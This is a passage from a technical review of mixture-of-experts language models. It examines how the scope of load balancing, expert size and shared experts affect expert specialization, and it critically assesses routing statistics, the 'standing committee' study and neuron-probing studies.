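Developers choose how to balance the load across experts, as well as how large to make the experts and whether to share some. Balancing can change which text each expert receives even if the experts themselves stay the same, so it can hide an effect of expert design or produce a similar one. Its influence depends largely on the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which the developer encourages even use of the experts.

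### One batch of code and one of prose

Suppose a layer has eight experts and the router sends each token to one of them with near-certainty. One batch contains 800 tokens of code and another 800 tokens of prose. Each batch has equal amounts of eight kinds of token, such as punctuation and numbers. Local balancing computes the standard penalty separately for each batch and averages the results, while pooled balancing computes it once over all 1,600 tokens.

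| How the router sorts tokens | What one expert receives | Local penalty | Pooled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | 200 tokens of code, or 200 of prose | 2α | α |
| By kind of token | For example, 100 punctuation marks from code and 100 from prose | α | α |
| At random | 100 tokens of code and 100 of prose | α | α |

When the router sorts by subject, four experts share the code. Each gets a quarter of the code batch, twice the fair share of an eighth, so its $f_i$ is 2 and its $P_i$ is 1/4. The penalty for that batch is α × 4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2α, and the prose batch has the same penalty. Local balancing therefore pushes code towards the four prose experts until all eight receive equal amounts. In the pooled batch, every expert gets its fair share, so every $f_i$ is 1. Moving probability from one expert to another then leaves the penalty unchanged, so only the language-modelling loss affects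 how the router sorts tokens.

Local balancing still lets the router sort tokens by anything that is equally common in every batch, such as punctuation. Experts in such a layer would resemble the punctuation expert described earlier and would not be selective by subject.

Pooled balancing still has some effect on how experts divide up subjects. If code made up only a quarter of the pooled tokens, the penalty would be 1.25α with four experts on code and four on prose. It would fall to α with two on code and six on prose.

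Local balancing is also Lasy and colleagues' second argument for mixed experts, since it forces experts to share each subject and therefore to take several. They note that OLMoE uses batches of 4 million tokens, but a batch is the text used in one training step, and the load can be balanced over much smaller amounts of text. According to *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), OLMoE balanced the load over micro-batches, the small portions into which training software divides each batch.

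### Pooling the counts

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, argue that most open-source training software had been balancing locally by default. A micro-batch often contains only a few sequences, and developers often fill it with text from one domain. If there are *B* micro-batches, the usual penalty and the pooled one are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{(j)} P_i^{(j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = \frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\, P_i^{(j)}$$

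Here $f_i^{(j)}$ and $P_i^{(j)}$ are expert $i$'s scaled share of tokens and its average probability in micro-batch *j*, and $\bar f_i$ is its scaled share over the whole batch. To compute $\bar f_i$, the GPUs only need to exchange one count per expert. Each GPU can keep its own probabilities, because averaging the GPUs' penalties gives the same result as pooling the probabilities first.

If there are too few GPUs to process the whole batch at once, the GPUs process it in several rounds before updating the model. Qiu and colleagues keep a running total of the counts across these rounds and reset it after each update. This is approximate because the early rounds use incomplete counts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* warns that people often use "global load balancing" for several different scopes, including approximations of this kind.

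Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes, the largest with 42.8 billion parameters, on up to 400 billion tokens. All had small experts and four shared experts, and activated four routed experts per token. The smallest models had 64 experts per layer and the larger ones had 160. Each comparison changed the balancing scope but kept the design the same.

| Model and training tokens | Scope, in sequences | Perplexity on held-out text | MMLU score |
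|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B, 120B tokens | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| 3.4B, 400B tokens | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 |
| 15B, 400B tokens | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 |
| 43B, 120B tokens | 8 → 128, with a running total | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 |

A scope of 512 sequences covered the whole batch in the 120-billion-token runs and half of it in the 400-billion-token runs. A summary by Qwen, the Alibaba team that led the study, slightly overstates the results by claiming better performance in every setting and on every task, since the 15B model's score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, fell from 64.38 to 64.31. But perplexity fell in every comparison, by amounts equivalent to roughly 0.8–1.8% of the loss. Liew and colleagues obtained a comparable gain of about 1.6% by splitting experts, though in a different setup.

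A wider scope includes more varied text and more tokens, which make the counts less noisy. To separate the effects of variety and noise, Qiu and colleagues counted a random sample from the whole batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. The smallest model's perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full pool (8.038) and well below its perplexity with local balancing (8.167). The variety of the text therefore explains nearly all of the gain.

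Weakening the local penalty did not have the same effect. Reducing its weight from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only to 8.154, and reducing it further to 0.001 gave 8.159.

Pooled balancing also helped more when it began earlier. Over 100,000 training steps, perplexity was 7.199 with pooling from the start, 7.283 with a switch from local to pooled balancing after 10,000 steps, and 7.383 with no pooling. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routers settling on their choices early in training. If so, the balancing method used early on could still affect the released model.

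### How much selectivity rose

To measure specialization, Qiu and colleagues ran held-out text from several domains through the models and recorded the fraction of each domain's tokens routed to each expert. If routing were uniform, each expert would receive about 6% of the tokens in the smallest model and 2.5% in the larger ones. With local balancing, experts received mostly equal fractions of the English literature tokens, and no expert received more than 15% of the code or mathematics tokens. With pooled balancing, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens.

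The most frequently selected experts also varied with the type of text. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of these experts, while code used a largely different set. General English instructions had fewer frequently selected experts.

Qiu and colleagues call this specialization interpretable, but they measured routing selectivity, not irreplaceability or readability. They acknowledge relying mainly on selection frequencies without more rigorous validation.

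Pooling slows training because uneven use of experts within a micro-batch leaves some chips idle. The 43B model trained 5.8% slower with pooling. Adding back a local penalty at 1% of the pooled penalty's weight cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

Other developers have widened the scope of balancing for similar reasons. Qiu and colleagues say that Qwen3's MoE models use pooled balancing, and *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) adopts it to encourage specialization. *$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) aims for even use of experts over the whole data distribution, because a full batch is only a sample of it.

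### DeepSeek-V3's adjustable biases

DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which adjusts each expert's selection bias, mentioned earlier. After each training step, the method counts the tokens each expert received in the whole batch. It then lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount γ and raises the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. In V3, γ was 0.001 for most of training and zero for the last 500 billion tokens.

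Suppose Expert A has been overloaded for 50 steps and its bias has fallen from 0 to −0.05, while Expert B's bias is still 0. For a token with affinities of 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B, A still ranks above B, because 0.75 is more than 0.50. But for a token with affinities of 0.52 and 0.50, B now ranks above A. The bias moves tokens with nearly equal affinities first, so the tokens that suit an expert best can stay with it. The bias also adds no gradient that competes with the language-modelling loss.

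V3 still uses an auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance. The loss penalizes uneven use of experts within each sequence, with a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight in *Switch Transformers*.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares two 16B models, one balanced by a penalty on each sequence and the other by biases alone. It charts each expert's load, relative to a perfectly even load, on three kinds of text from the Pile. Loads differed more between kinds of text in the model with biases, and an appendix reports the same tendency across all layers. The report gives no overall figure, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

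The two models differ in both method and scope, since one used a penalty applied to single sequences and the other used biases applied to whole batches. To separate these factors, DeepSeek also applied the penalty to whole batches in smaller models.

| Balancing | Validation loss, 1B model | Validation loss, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty over each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Penalty over each batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
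| Biases adjusted over each batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The differences are only about 0.2% of the loss, less than the variation between random starting points in Liew and colleagues' models. However, the same pattern appears at both sizes, and Qiu and colleagues found a much larger effect of scope. Their smallest model had a perplexity of 8.521 with biases adjusted over four sequences and 8.080 with biases adjusted over 512.

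Balancing load over a wide scope therefore seems to explain most of the quality gain that DeepSeek credits to biases. It may also explain the increase in selectivity, but DeepSeek does not report expert loads for the model trained with a balancing penalty over each batch.

### A test with eight languages

Specialization is hard to measure in ordinary training text because nobody knows what the ideal routing would be. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, therefore uses equal amounts of text from Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Its main model has one layer, 270 million parameters and 32 experts, four of them active per token, so each language could have four experts to itself.

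They measure specialization as routing purity, the average over experts of the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from one language:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_d q_i^d$$

where $q_i^d$ is the share of expert *i*'s tokens that are in language *d*. Purity is 1 if every expert serves one language and 1/8 if every expert receives all eight equally. In the earlier example with code and prose, it would be 1 for routing by subject and 1/2 for the other two ways.

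Falke and colleagues also measure utilization, which falls below 1 when some experts receive less than their fair share:

$$\text{utilization} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(\ell_i, \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the expert's share of all tokens. They compute both measures over the whole batch, whatever the scope of the balancing.

Digits, names and punctuation occur in every language, so purity counts only tokens that a separate classifier can confidently assign to one language. Falke and colleagues also trained models in which each language had four experts and its tokens could use only those. The loss was highest when they applied this rule to every token. It was lowest when they applied the rule to about half the tokens and let the router place the rest, and this loss was also lower than that of every learned router they tested. Separating experts by language can therefore improve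 a model, but complete separation makes it worse.

Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations with four balancing methods, including the standard penalty and DeepSeek's biases, and scopes from one to 64 sequences. With a scope of one sequence, weakening the penalty raised purity but lowered utilization almost in proportion. With wider scopes, models could have more of both. Scope had a much larger effect than the choice of method, though they tested the biases only at the widest scope. A combined measure of purity and utilization had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation loss, so models that scored high on it usually predicted text better.

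This result reversed when each expert could process only a limited number of tokens. Under such a limit, as in *Switch Transformers*, a full expert skips any further tokens, so uneven use within a small batch causes skipping. The lowest loss then came from strong balancing over a narrow scope, where purity was low.

Falke and colleagues then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Utilization was about 0.96 at scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences, but wider scopes gave lower losses. The gains were largest on specialized text such as mathematics. They take this as a sign of greater specialization, which is plausible, but they could not check it using purity, which is defined only for the eight-language data.

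The languages also make the test unusually easy. A router can recognize a Thai word from its script alone, so it can achieve high purity without detecting what a passage is about. The study shows that narrow balancing can prevent selectivity even when the categories are obvious, but we can't infer from it how selective experts would become for subjects such as law and medicine.

Falke and colleagues varied granularity by using quarter-size experts in their main models, and in an appendix they tested experts half and a quarter of that size with the same total and active parameters. The effects of scope and method were similar at all three sizes. With smaller experts, the models with the lowest loss had higher purity and lower utilization. This suggests that small experts benefit more from selective routing, but it does not show how much splitting experts raises purity under the same balancing.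 The study also did not compare models with and without shared experts.

The result is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues' finding that weaker balancing made larger experts preferable. Both studies suggest that the best balancing depends on expert size, but in opposite directions.

### The same experts with different routing rules

Wide balancing lets experts specialize by subject, but may not be enough to make them do so. Wang and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, each with 14 billion parameters, 127 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. One was an ordinary MoE model. In the other, called EMO, the router had to choose experts for all tokens in a document from the same pool during training. The pool contained the experts with the highest average router probability over the document, and its size varied at random.

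This rule conflicts with local balancing, which spreads each document over many experts. Training was unstable until Wang and colleagues pooled the counts across GPUs. The pooled penalty then encouraged routing different documents to different experts.

After training on a trillion tokens, the ordinary model's experts specialized mostly in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, while groups of experts in EMO specialized in subjects such as mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject and tested the models on that subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the ordinary model lost about 10. With an eighth, they lost about 3 and 15 points. The complete models performed about equally well overall, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, EMO scored 12.0% and the ordinary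 model 13.9%.

Wang and colleagues list local balancing among the older features that separate OLMoE from their own models, so their ordinary model apparently used pooled balancing too. If so, its experts still mostly sorted tokens by low-level patterns even though it had small experts, a shared expert and a wide balancing scope. This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' results, because an expert can be used somewhat more often on mathematical text even if no small group of experts can handle mathematics alone.

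### What a comparison of released models can show

OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 illustrate the problem with comparing released models.

| Feature | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts per layer | 64 | 256 |
| Activation ratio | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Shared experts | None | 1 |
| Main balancing method | Penalty | Adjustable biases |
| Main balancing scope | Micro-batch | Whole batch |

If V3's experts were more selective by subject, the wider scope of load balancing alone could explain it, without the shared expert or the larger number of experts. If they were equally selective, the shared expert might have reduced selectivity while the wider scope increased it. Researchers would need to separate these effects before either result could count as evidence for or against DeepSeekMoE's claim.

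Load balancing can also confound comparisons between matched runs. Li and colleagues' models with and without shared experts also differed in batch size. If their software computed the load-balancing penalty separately on each GPU, it may have balanced load over a different number of tokens in each model, which could explain some of the difference they attribute to shared experts.

A comparison of expert sizes may be unfair even with identical balancing, because a setting that suits large experts may hold back small ones. Researchers would need to test each size with several balancing scopes and strengths, as Falke and colleagues did for three sizes, and also report how purity changes with size.

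## Which text goes to which expert in released models

Most published evidence that experts specialize comes from running text through a released model and recording which experts the router picks. These routing statistics measure routing selectivity directly, and collecting them doesn't require training or altering a model. But they do not show what an expert writes to the residual stream or whether another expert could replace it. Engmann and colleagues also found that the statistics do not reliably predict which removal does more harm.

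Shared experts process every token, so they have no routing pattern. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has two shared experts and picks six of 64 routed experts for each token. Its routing statistics cover only the choice of those six. Because the shared experts also add to the layer's output, a routed expert with half of the routing weight may supply much less than half of what the layer adds to the residual stream.

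### OLMoE's selective experts

To measure how selective OLMoE's experts are, Muennighoff and colleagues calculated the fraction of each source's tokens for which a given expert is among the eight active ones. Uniform routing would make this 12.5% for every expert. Many experts were well above or below that level for specialized sources, such as code from GitHub and scientific papers from arXiv. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the arXiv tokens. The router used experts much more evenly on C4, a broad sample of web pages.

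This fraction measures how much of a source goes to an expert, but not how much of the expert's input comes from that source. arXiv supplied 21 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens in OLMoE's training data. Under an even load, each expert processes an eighth of all tokens, or about 508 billion. An expert that received every arXiv token would get about 4% of its training input from arXiv, so it could use most of its capacity for something else.

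Muennighoff and colleagues computed a similar fraction for each vocabulary item, counting only the expert with the highest gate. Uniform routing would give 1/64, or 1.6%. In the layer they examined most closely, one expert was the top choice for 98% of occurrences of "Jesus" and another for 91% of occurrences of "brother". A third, which favoured connecting words, was the top choice for 55% of occurrences of "Therefore". These are among the highest-scoring items for each expert, so they don't show what else that expert receives.

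Experts may be selective by source largely because they are selective by word. The expert that favoured family words was among the three most active on books, where such words are common. Another, which favoured units and measurements, was active on both arXiv and GitHub. In later layers, the word the model was about to predict influenced routing more than the word it had just read.

The router settles on its choices early in training. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of a token's eight experts already matched the finished model's choices, compared with 12.5% by chance. This supports Qiu and colleagues' explanation of why pooled balancing helps most when it starts early.

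Muennighoff and colleagues also measured co-activation, the fraction of expert *i*'s tokens for which expert *j* is active too:

$$\frac{N_{i,j}}{N_i}$$

If the other seven active experts were a random draw from the remaining 63, co-activation would be about 11%. They found few pairs with high co-activation, though one pair of experts for connecting words reached 60%. They suggest the generally low values may mean that the experts' knowledge overlaps little, but this is weak evidence. In the hypothetical layer described earlier, the two newspaper experts were near-duplicates, but their co-activation was zero because each token used only one expert. Experts that are often active together may also have different functions.

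Muennighoff and colleagues ran the same analysis on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral that has eight large experts per layer and uses two per token. Each expert received close to the uniform 25% of tokens from every source. Expert size may not explain this difference from OLMoE, because Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mistral created Mixtral's experts from an ordinary trained model, a method called upcycling. The eight experts would then have started out the same, which may have kept them alike whatever their size. The possible range also differs, since an expert can receive at most eight times its uniform share in OLMoE and at most four times in Mixtral.

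### The same experts in nine subjects

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMoE and two other models. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. In every layer, they recorded the router's probabilities for each question, averaged them over each domain, and listed the domain's top experts. Each list has as many experts as the model activates per token. If *A* and *B* are the lists for two domains, their overlap is

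$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of eight that have seven experts in common contain nine experts altogether, so their overlap is 7/9, or 0.78.

The mean overlap was 0.87 in all three models. On average, two domains had more than seven of their top eight experts in common in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and between five and six of their top six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. By this measure, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's shared experts did not remove generalists from the routed pool, contrary to Dai and colleagues' expectations for the design.

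The paper reports the same mean, 0.8670, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though the models have different numbers of layers and experts. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. DeepSeek's figure is more doubtful because the paper's text repeats only the Qwen3 one. This matters because DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the only one of the three models with shared experts. The table gives a minimum of 0.71 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If that minimum is correct, the mean is at least 0.71 and the conclusion still holds.

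Wang, Xu and colleagues call the experts that rank high across domains a standing committee. Candidates must be on the lists of more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine. A candidate joins the committee unless another candidate is at least as good on both average rank and rank variance, and better on one of them. The chance values in the table are for domain lists drawn at random. The last two columns summarize the paper's results for individual layers.

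| Model | Shared experts | Active routed experts | Mean overlap | Overlap by chance | Committee size | Median share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1–3 | 28% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1–4 | 42% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 1–5 | 40% | 5 of 48 |

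The committee captures most of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, although the paper's abstract claims that it does so consistently. The rule for choosing members tends to keep committees small, so committee size is a poor measure of how many generalists a layer has. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert ranked first in all nine domains. No other expert could equal its average rank or have a lower variance, so the committee has one member, however many other experts appear on every list.

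Wang, Xu and colleagues also report Gini coefficients, which measure how unevenly a layer distributes weight among its experts. A value of 0 means a perfectly even distribution, and a value near 1 means a small share of the experts gets almost all the weight. The averages are 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But a layer that always gave equal weight to the same eight of 64 experts would have a Gini coefficient of 1 − 8/64, or 0.875, so the high values add little to the finding that the same few experts recur.

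### Reading the router at the last token

By default, the study recorded the router's probabilities only at the last token of each question. MMLU prompts commonly end with "Answer:", and if these did, the study compared how the router treats a colon in nine contexts. The subject can still influence the colon's vector through attention, but the token and the task of choosing an option are the same in every domain.

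OLMoE's own analysis suggests that the reading position or the question format matters a great deal. In the committee study, three of the 64 experts in OLMoE's last layer receive 44% of the routing weight, compared with less than 5% if all experts were weighted equally. The load-balancing penalty discourages such concentration over ordinary text, and Muennighoff and colleagues, who counted every token, found fairly even use of experts on web pages.

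Wang, Xu and colleagues extended their study to C4 only for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using 1,000 samples in ten languages, arranged into four language groups. Committees again had one to four members, with 12–66% of the routing weight. C4's web pages have no common question format, so this is some evidence that generalist routed experts exist outside MMLU. The paper gives no overlap figure for C4 and does not specify where in these samples the routing was measured.

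The committees also differ between MMLU and C4. In the 14 layers for which the paper reports C4 results, the MMLU committees have 32 members, and only eight of them are on the C4 committee for the same layer. By chance, about one would be on both, so some experts rank high on both kinds of text, but most of the membership depends on the text. The strict selection rule may explain some of the difference, since an expert can miss the committee and still be among the layer's top six.

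Committee membership is also sensitive to how many top experts each list contains. When Wang, Xu and colleagues used lists of six experts for OLMoE instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained. With lists of 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

They then blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the model gave no answer to about a third of the questions. They acknowledge that they did not systematically block other experts for comparison. The drop is also hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' random-routing test. Choosing six experts at random would usually leave out a small committee too, but it lowered the same model's accuracy by only 1.2 points. The two tests used different tasks and set the remaining gates differently, so a control experiment is needed to show whether blocking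 the committee does more harm than blocking other experts.

Experts used in every subject can still be specialized. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that individual tokens such as "which", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee members in several domains. The hypothetical punctuation expert would qualify for such a committee, even though it handles only punctuation. Domains can also share the same top experts but weight them differently. The study's method keeps only domains whose questions form a distinct cluster in the router's probabilities.

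### What follows from a linear router

A router computes its scores with a linear map, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, try to explain selectivity from that fact alone. Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the vectors of two tokens as they reach the router, and let *P* be the matrix whose rows are the router's vectors for the experts. The raw scores are then $Ph_i$ and $Ph_j$. Let Π be the projection onto the few directions in which the vectors vary most. The paper proves that

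$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert + \lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

The first term on the right is the distance between the tokens along the main directions, multiplied by the most the router can stretch such a distance. The second term covers the other directions and is small if the vectors vary little along them. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores. Plots for five released models show this pattern.

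According to the paper's abstract, similar vectors are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the proof shows only that they are sufficient. A router that turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores loses many differences between vectors, so two dissimilar tokens can get the same scores. The paper's plots include many such pairs.

Similar scores may also lead to different experts when two experts nearly tie for the last place. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this by keeping only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but a different expert took sixth place for more than 40% of tokens.

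They conclude that specialization is a property of the model's vectors and not of the routing architecture, which goes further than their proof. Training shapes the vectors, the router and the experts together, so using smaller experts or adding a shared one could change all three. The inequality holds for a linear router with any number of experts, but it doesn't predict whether a layer with 256 small experts will be more selective than one with 16 large ones.

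Their other proof concerns load balancing. Suppose that each token's vector is the sum of a part μ that all tokens in a batch have in common and a part that averages to zero over the batch. Expert *i* then gets a score of $a_i = \mu^{\top} e_i$ from the common part, where $e_i$ is its router vector. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so the individual parts cancel in the average over *T* tokens:

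$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{i,t} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + a_i - \bar a\right)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean of $a_i$ over the *N* experts. The average probabilities are equal only if every $a_i$ is the same. The common part then raises all scores equally, so it does not affect the router's choice.

In a batch that contains only code, the common part would include whatever marks a token as code, so balancing over that batch would train the router to ignore this signal. This offers a mathematical reason for the effect of balancing scope described in the previous section. The proof uses a simplified penalty and leaves out the language-modelling loss, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect real routers to weaken the common signal rather than remove it. They found such weakening in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a model trained with a balancing penalty.

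### Solutions to the same problem

The study's best-known result seems to be evidence against specialization. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the router's selections. They then compared pairs of these sets with the same overlap measure as the committee study.

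Routing overlapped by about 60% between solutions to the same problem by different writers, and by about the same amount between solutions to different problems by the same writer. It overlapped much more between two attempts at the same problem by the same writer. So the writer's style affected routing about as much as the choice of problem did.

However, all the texts were competition mathematics, so a router could send them all to a separate group of mathematics experts and still produce this result.

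The 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the sets were. If each set is a random selection of a fraction *q* of the experts, the expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

Sets that each contain half of the experts would overlap by 33% by chance, and sets that each contain three-quarters would overlap by 60%. A layer that uses its experts fairly evenly needs a large fraction of them to cover 80% of selections, so some of the overlap could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report how much overlap chance would produce.

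Another experiment, on gpt-oss-20b, helps to interpret the standing committees. In its later layers, the model used nearly the same experts to read an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the patterns diverged once it began to write its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then used one paragraph to find the 12 most-used of 32 experts, and kept only those 12 in the last two layers. This raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised the loss on answers substantially.

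They suspect that the prompts look alike in these layers because gpt-oss-20b opens its answers in a standard way, so its last layers prepare the same output after every prompt. ERNIE-4.5, a comparable model that does not write out its reasoning, did not show this collapse. If the explanation is right, the end of a prompt, where the committee study read the router, is a particularly poor place to look for differences between subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick themselves suggest that standing committees may reflect sentence structure shared by the test questions.

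### How far the findings conflict

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they counted different things and compared them with different baselines.

| Finding | What the researchers counted | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| An OLMoE expert receives nearly all arXiv tokens | Every token from a source | 12.5%, uniform routing |
| An OLMoE expert is the top choice for 98% of occurrences of one word | Every occurrence of a vocabulary item | 1.6%, uniform routing |
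| Nine MMLU domains have mostly the same top experts | By default, the last token of each question | None in the paper; 0.03–0.07 by chance |
| Solutions to one problem overlap by about 60% | Every token of a solution | Other solutions, all in mathematics |

The other findings don't contradict the first, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick support it. They compared 100 sequences of web text with 100 of mathematical text, and pairs from different datasets tended to have less similar vectors and expert use than pairs from the same dataset. Their doubts concern smaller differences, such as those between two problems or two prompts. Context also affects which experts a word goes to. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

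OLMoE is a counterexample to the claim that routed experts need a shared expert to be selective. DeepSeek-V2-Lite suggests that shared experts are not enough to make a model route different subjects to different experts, at least at the end of a multiple-choice question. But we don't know how similar its routing across subjects would have been without them.

Differences between released models are hard to attribute to design. Qwen3-30B-A3B's lowest overlap between domains was 0.53, compared with 0.71 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.80 in OLMoE. It has twice as many routed experts as either of them, which might have made its domains more distinct. But its developers also balanced the load over a wider scope than OLMoE's did, and it differs from both models in training data and size.

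Two models with the same architecture can route differently. Moonlight has the same design as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including its expert size and its use of shared experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router responds less to the direction that tokens have in common than to the next most important directions, but they did not find this in Moonlight. Expert size and sharing cannot explain the difference, but Moonlight's developers used a different optimizer and no balancing penalty, and either choice could explain it.

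## Whether individual experts can be read

Routing statistics show what an expert receives, but not whether a short description can capture it. Two 2026 studies that tried to write such descriptions for OLMoE and other models reached nearly opposite conclusions. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts do narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical text), while Lasy and colleagues found that each expert handles many unrelated topics.

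### Probing neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues began with single neurons. They used *k*-sparse probing, which measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from the activations of only *k* neurons. (This *k* has nothing to do with *K*, the number of active experts.) For each concept and each expert, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and keep the ones that the router sends to the expert.
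2. Record the activation $h_j$ of every neuron *j* in the expert on each of these tokens.
3. Compute the gap between each neuron's average activation on examples of the concept (*y* = 1) and on other tokens (*y* = 0), and keep the *k* neurons with the largest gaps:

$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|$$

4. Train a logistic regression on those *k* neurons with three-quarters of the tokens, and compute its F1 on the rest.

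For an ordinary feed-forward block, the steps are the same, except that the block processes all 5,000 tokens.

The study covered 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX such as denominators, 20 elements of computer code, and 10 simple properties of text such as containing a digit. It compared six MoE models with six ordinary ones. For each concept and each *k* from 1 to 64, Herbst and colleagues probed every layer, plus every expert in the MoE models, and reported the best result.

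With a single neuron, the MoE models often scored nearly as high as with 64, while the ordinary models did much worse. The gap narrowed as the number of neurons, *k*, grew. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, an ordinary model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters. Among the MoE models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth, but beat comparable ordinary models.

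Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons in experts are less polysemantic, but their test measures this only indirectly. A high score at *k* = 1 shows that one neuron is enough to detect a concept, but not that the neuron responds to nothing else. For example, a neuron that responded to both denominators and Welsh place names would still detect denominators very well if the sample contained few Welsh place names.

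### More experts, more chances

Reporting only the best expert favours models with many experts. The table shows how many experts or blocks the search could choose from in four of the models, and how many test tokens each expert or block would get if the load were even.

| Model | Activation ratio | Experts or blocks to choose from | Neurons in each | Test tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (ordinary) | – | 32 | 11,008 | 1,250 |
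| Mixtral 8x7B | 1/4 | 256 | 14,336 | about 310 |
| OLMoE | 1/8 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1/16 | 6,144 | 768 | about 80 |

Small test sets make scores noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. A probe that is right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of getting 78 out of 78 test tokens right. If every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B had such a probe, one or two of the 6,144 would have a perfect score by luck. With 1,250 test tokens, this would essentially never happen. Herbst and colleagues describe only a training portion and a test portion, so they apparently chose the best expert with the same tokens used for the reported score.

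Keeping only the routed tokens causes another problem, because the router may have already selected tokens that contain the concept being probed. Nearly all the tokens that reach the hypothetical punctuation-only expert are punctuation, so a classifier that always predicts "punctuation" would have an F1 close to 1, whatever the neurons' activations. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they do not mention rebalancing the tokens afterwards. Part of the advantage at *k* = 1 may therefore come from the router's selectivity.

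The finding could still be right despite these problems, and it agrees with the toy models of Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, in which MoE networks had less superposition than ordinary ones. But the size of the gap is uncertain. A fairer comparison would choose the best expert on separate tokens and test the ordinary blocks on the same filtered samples.

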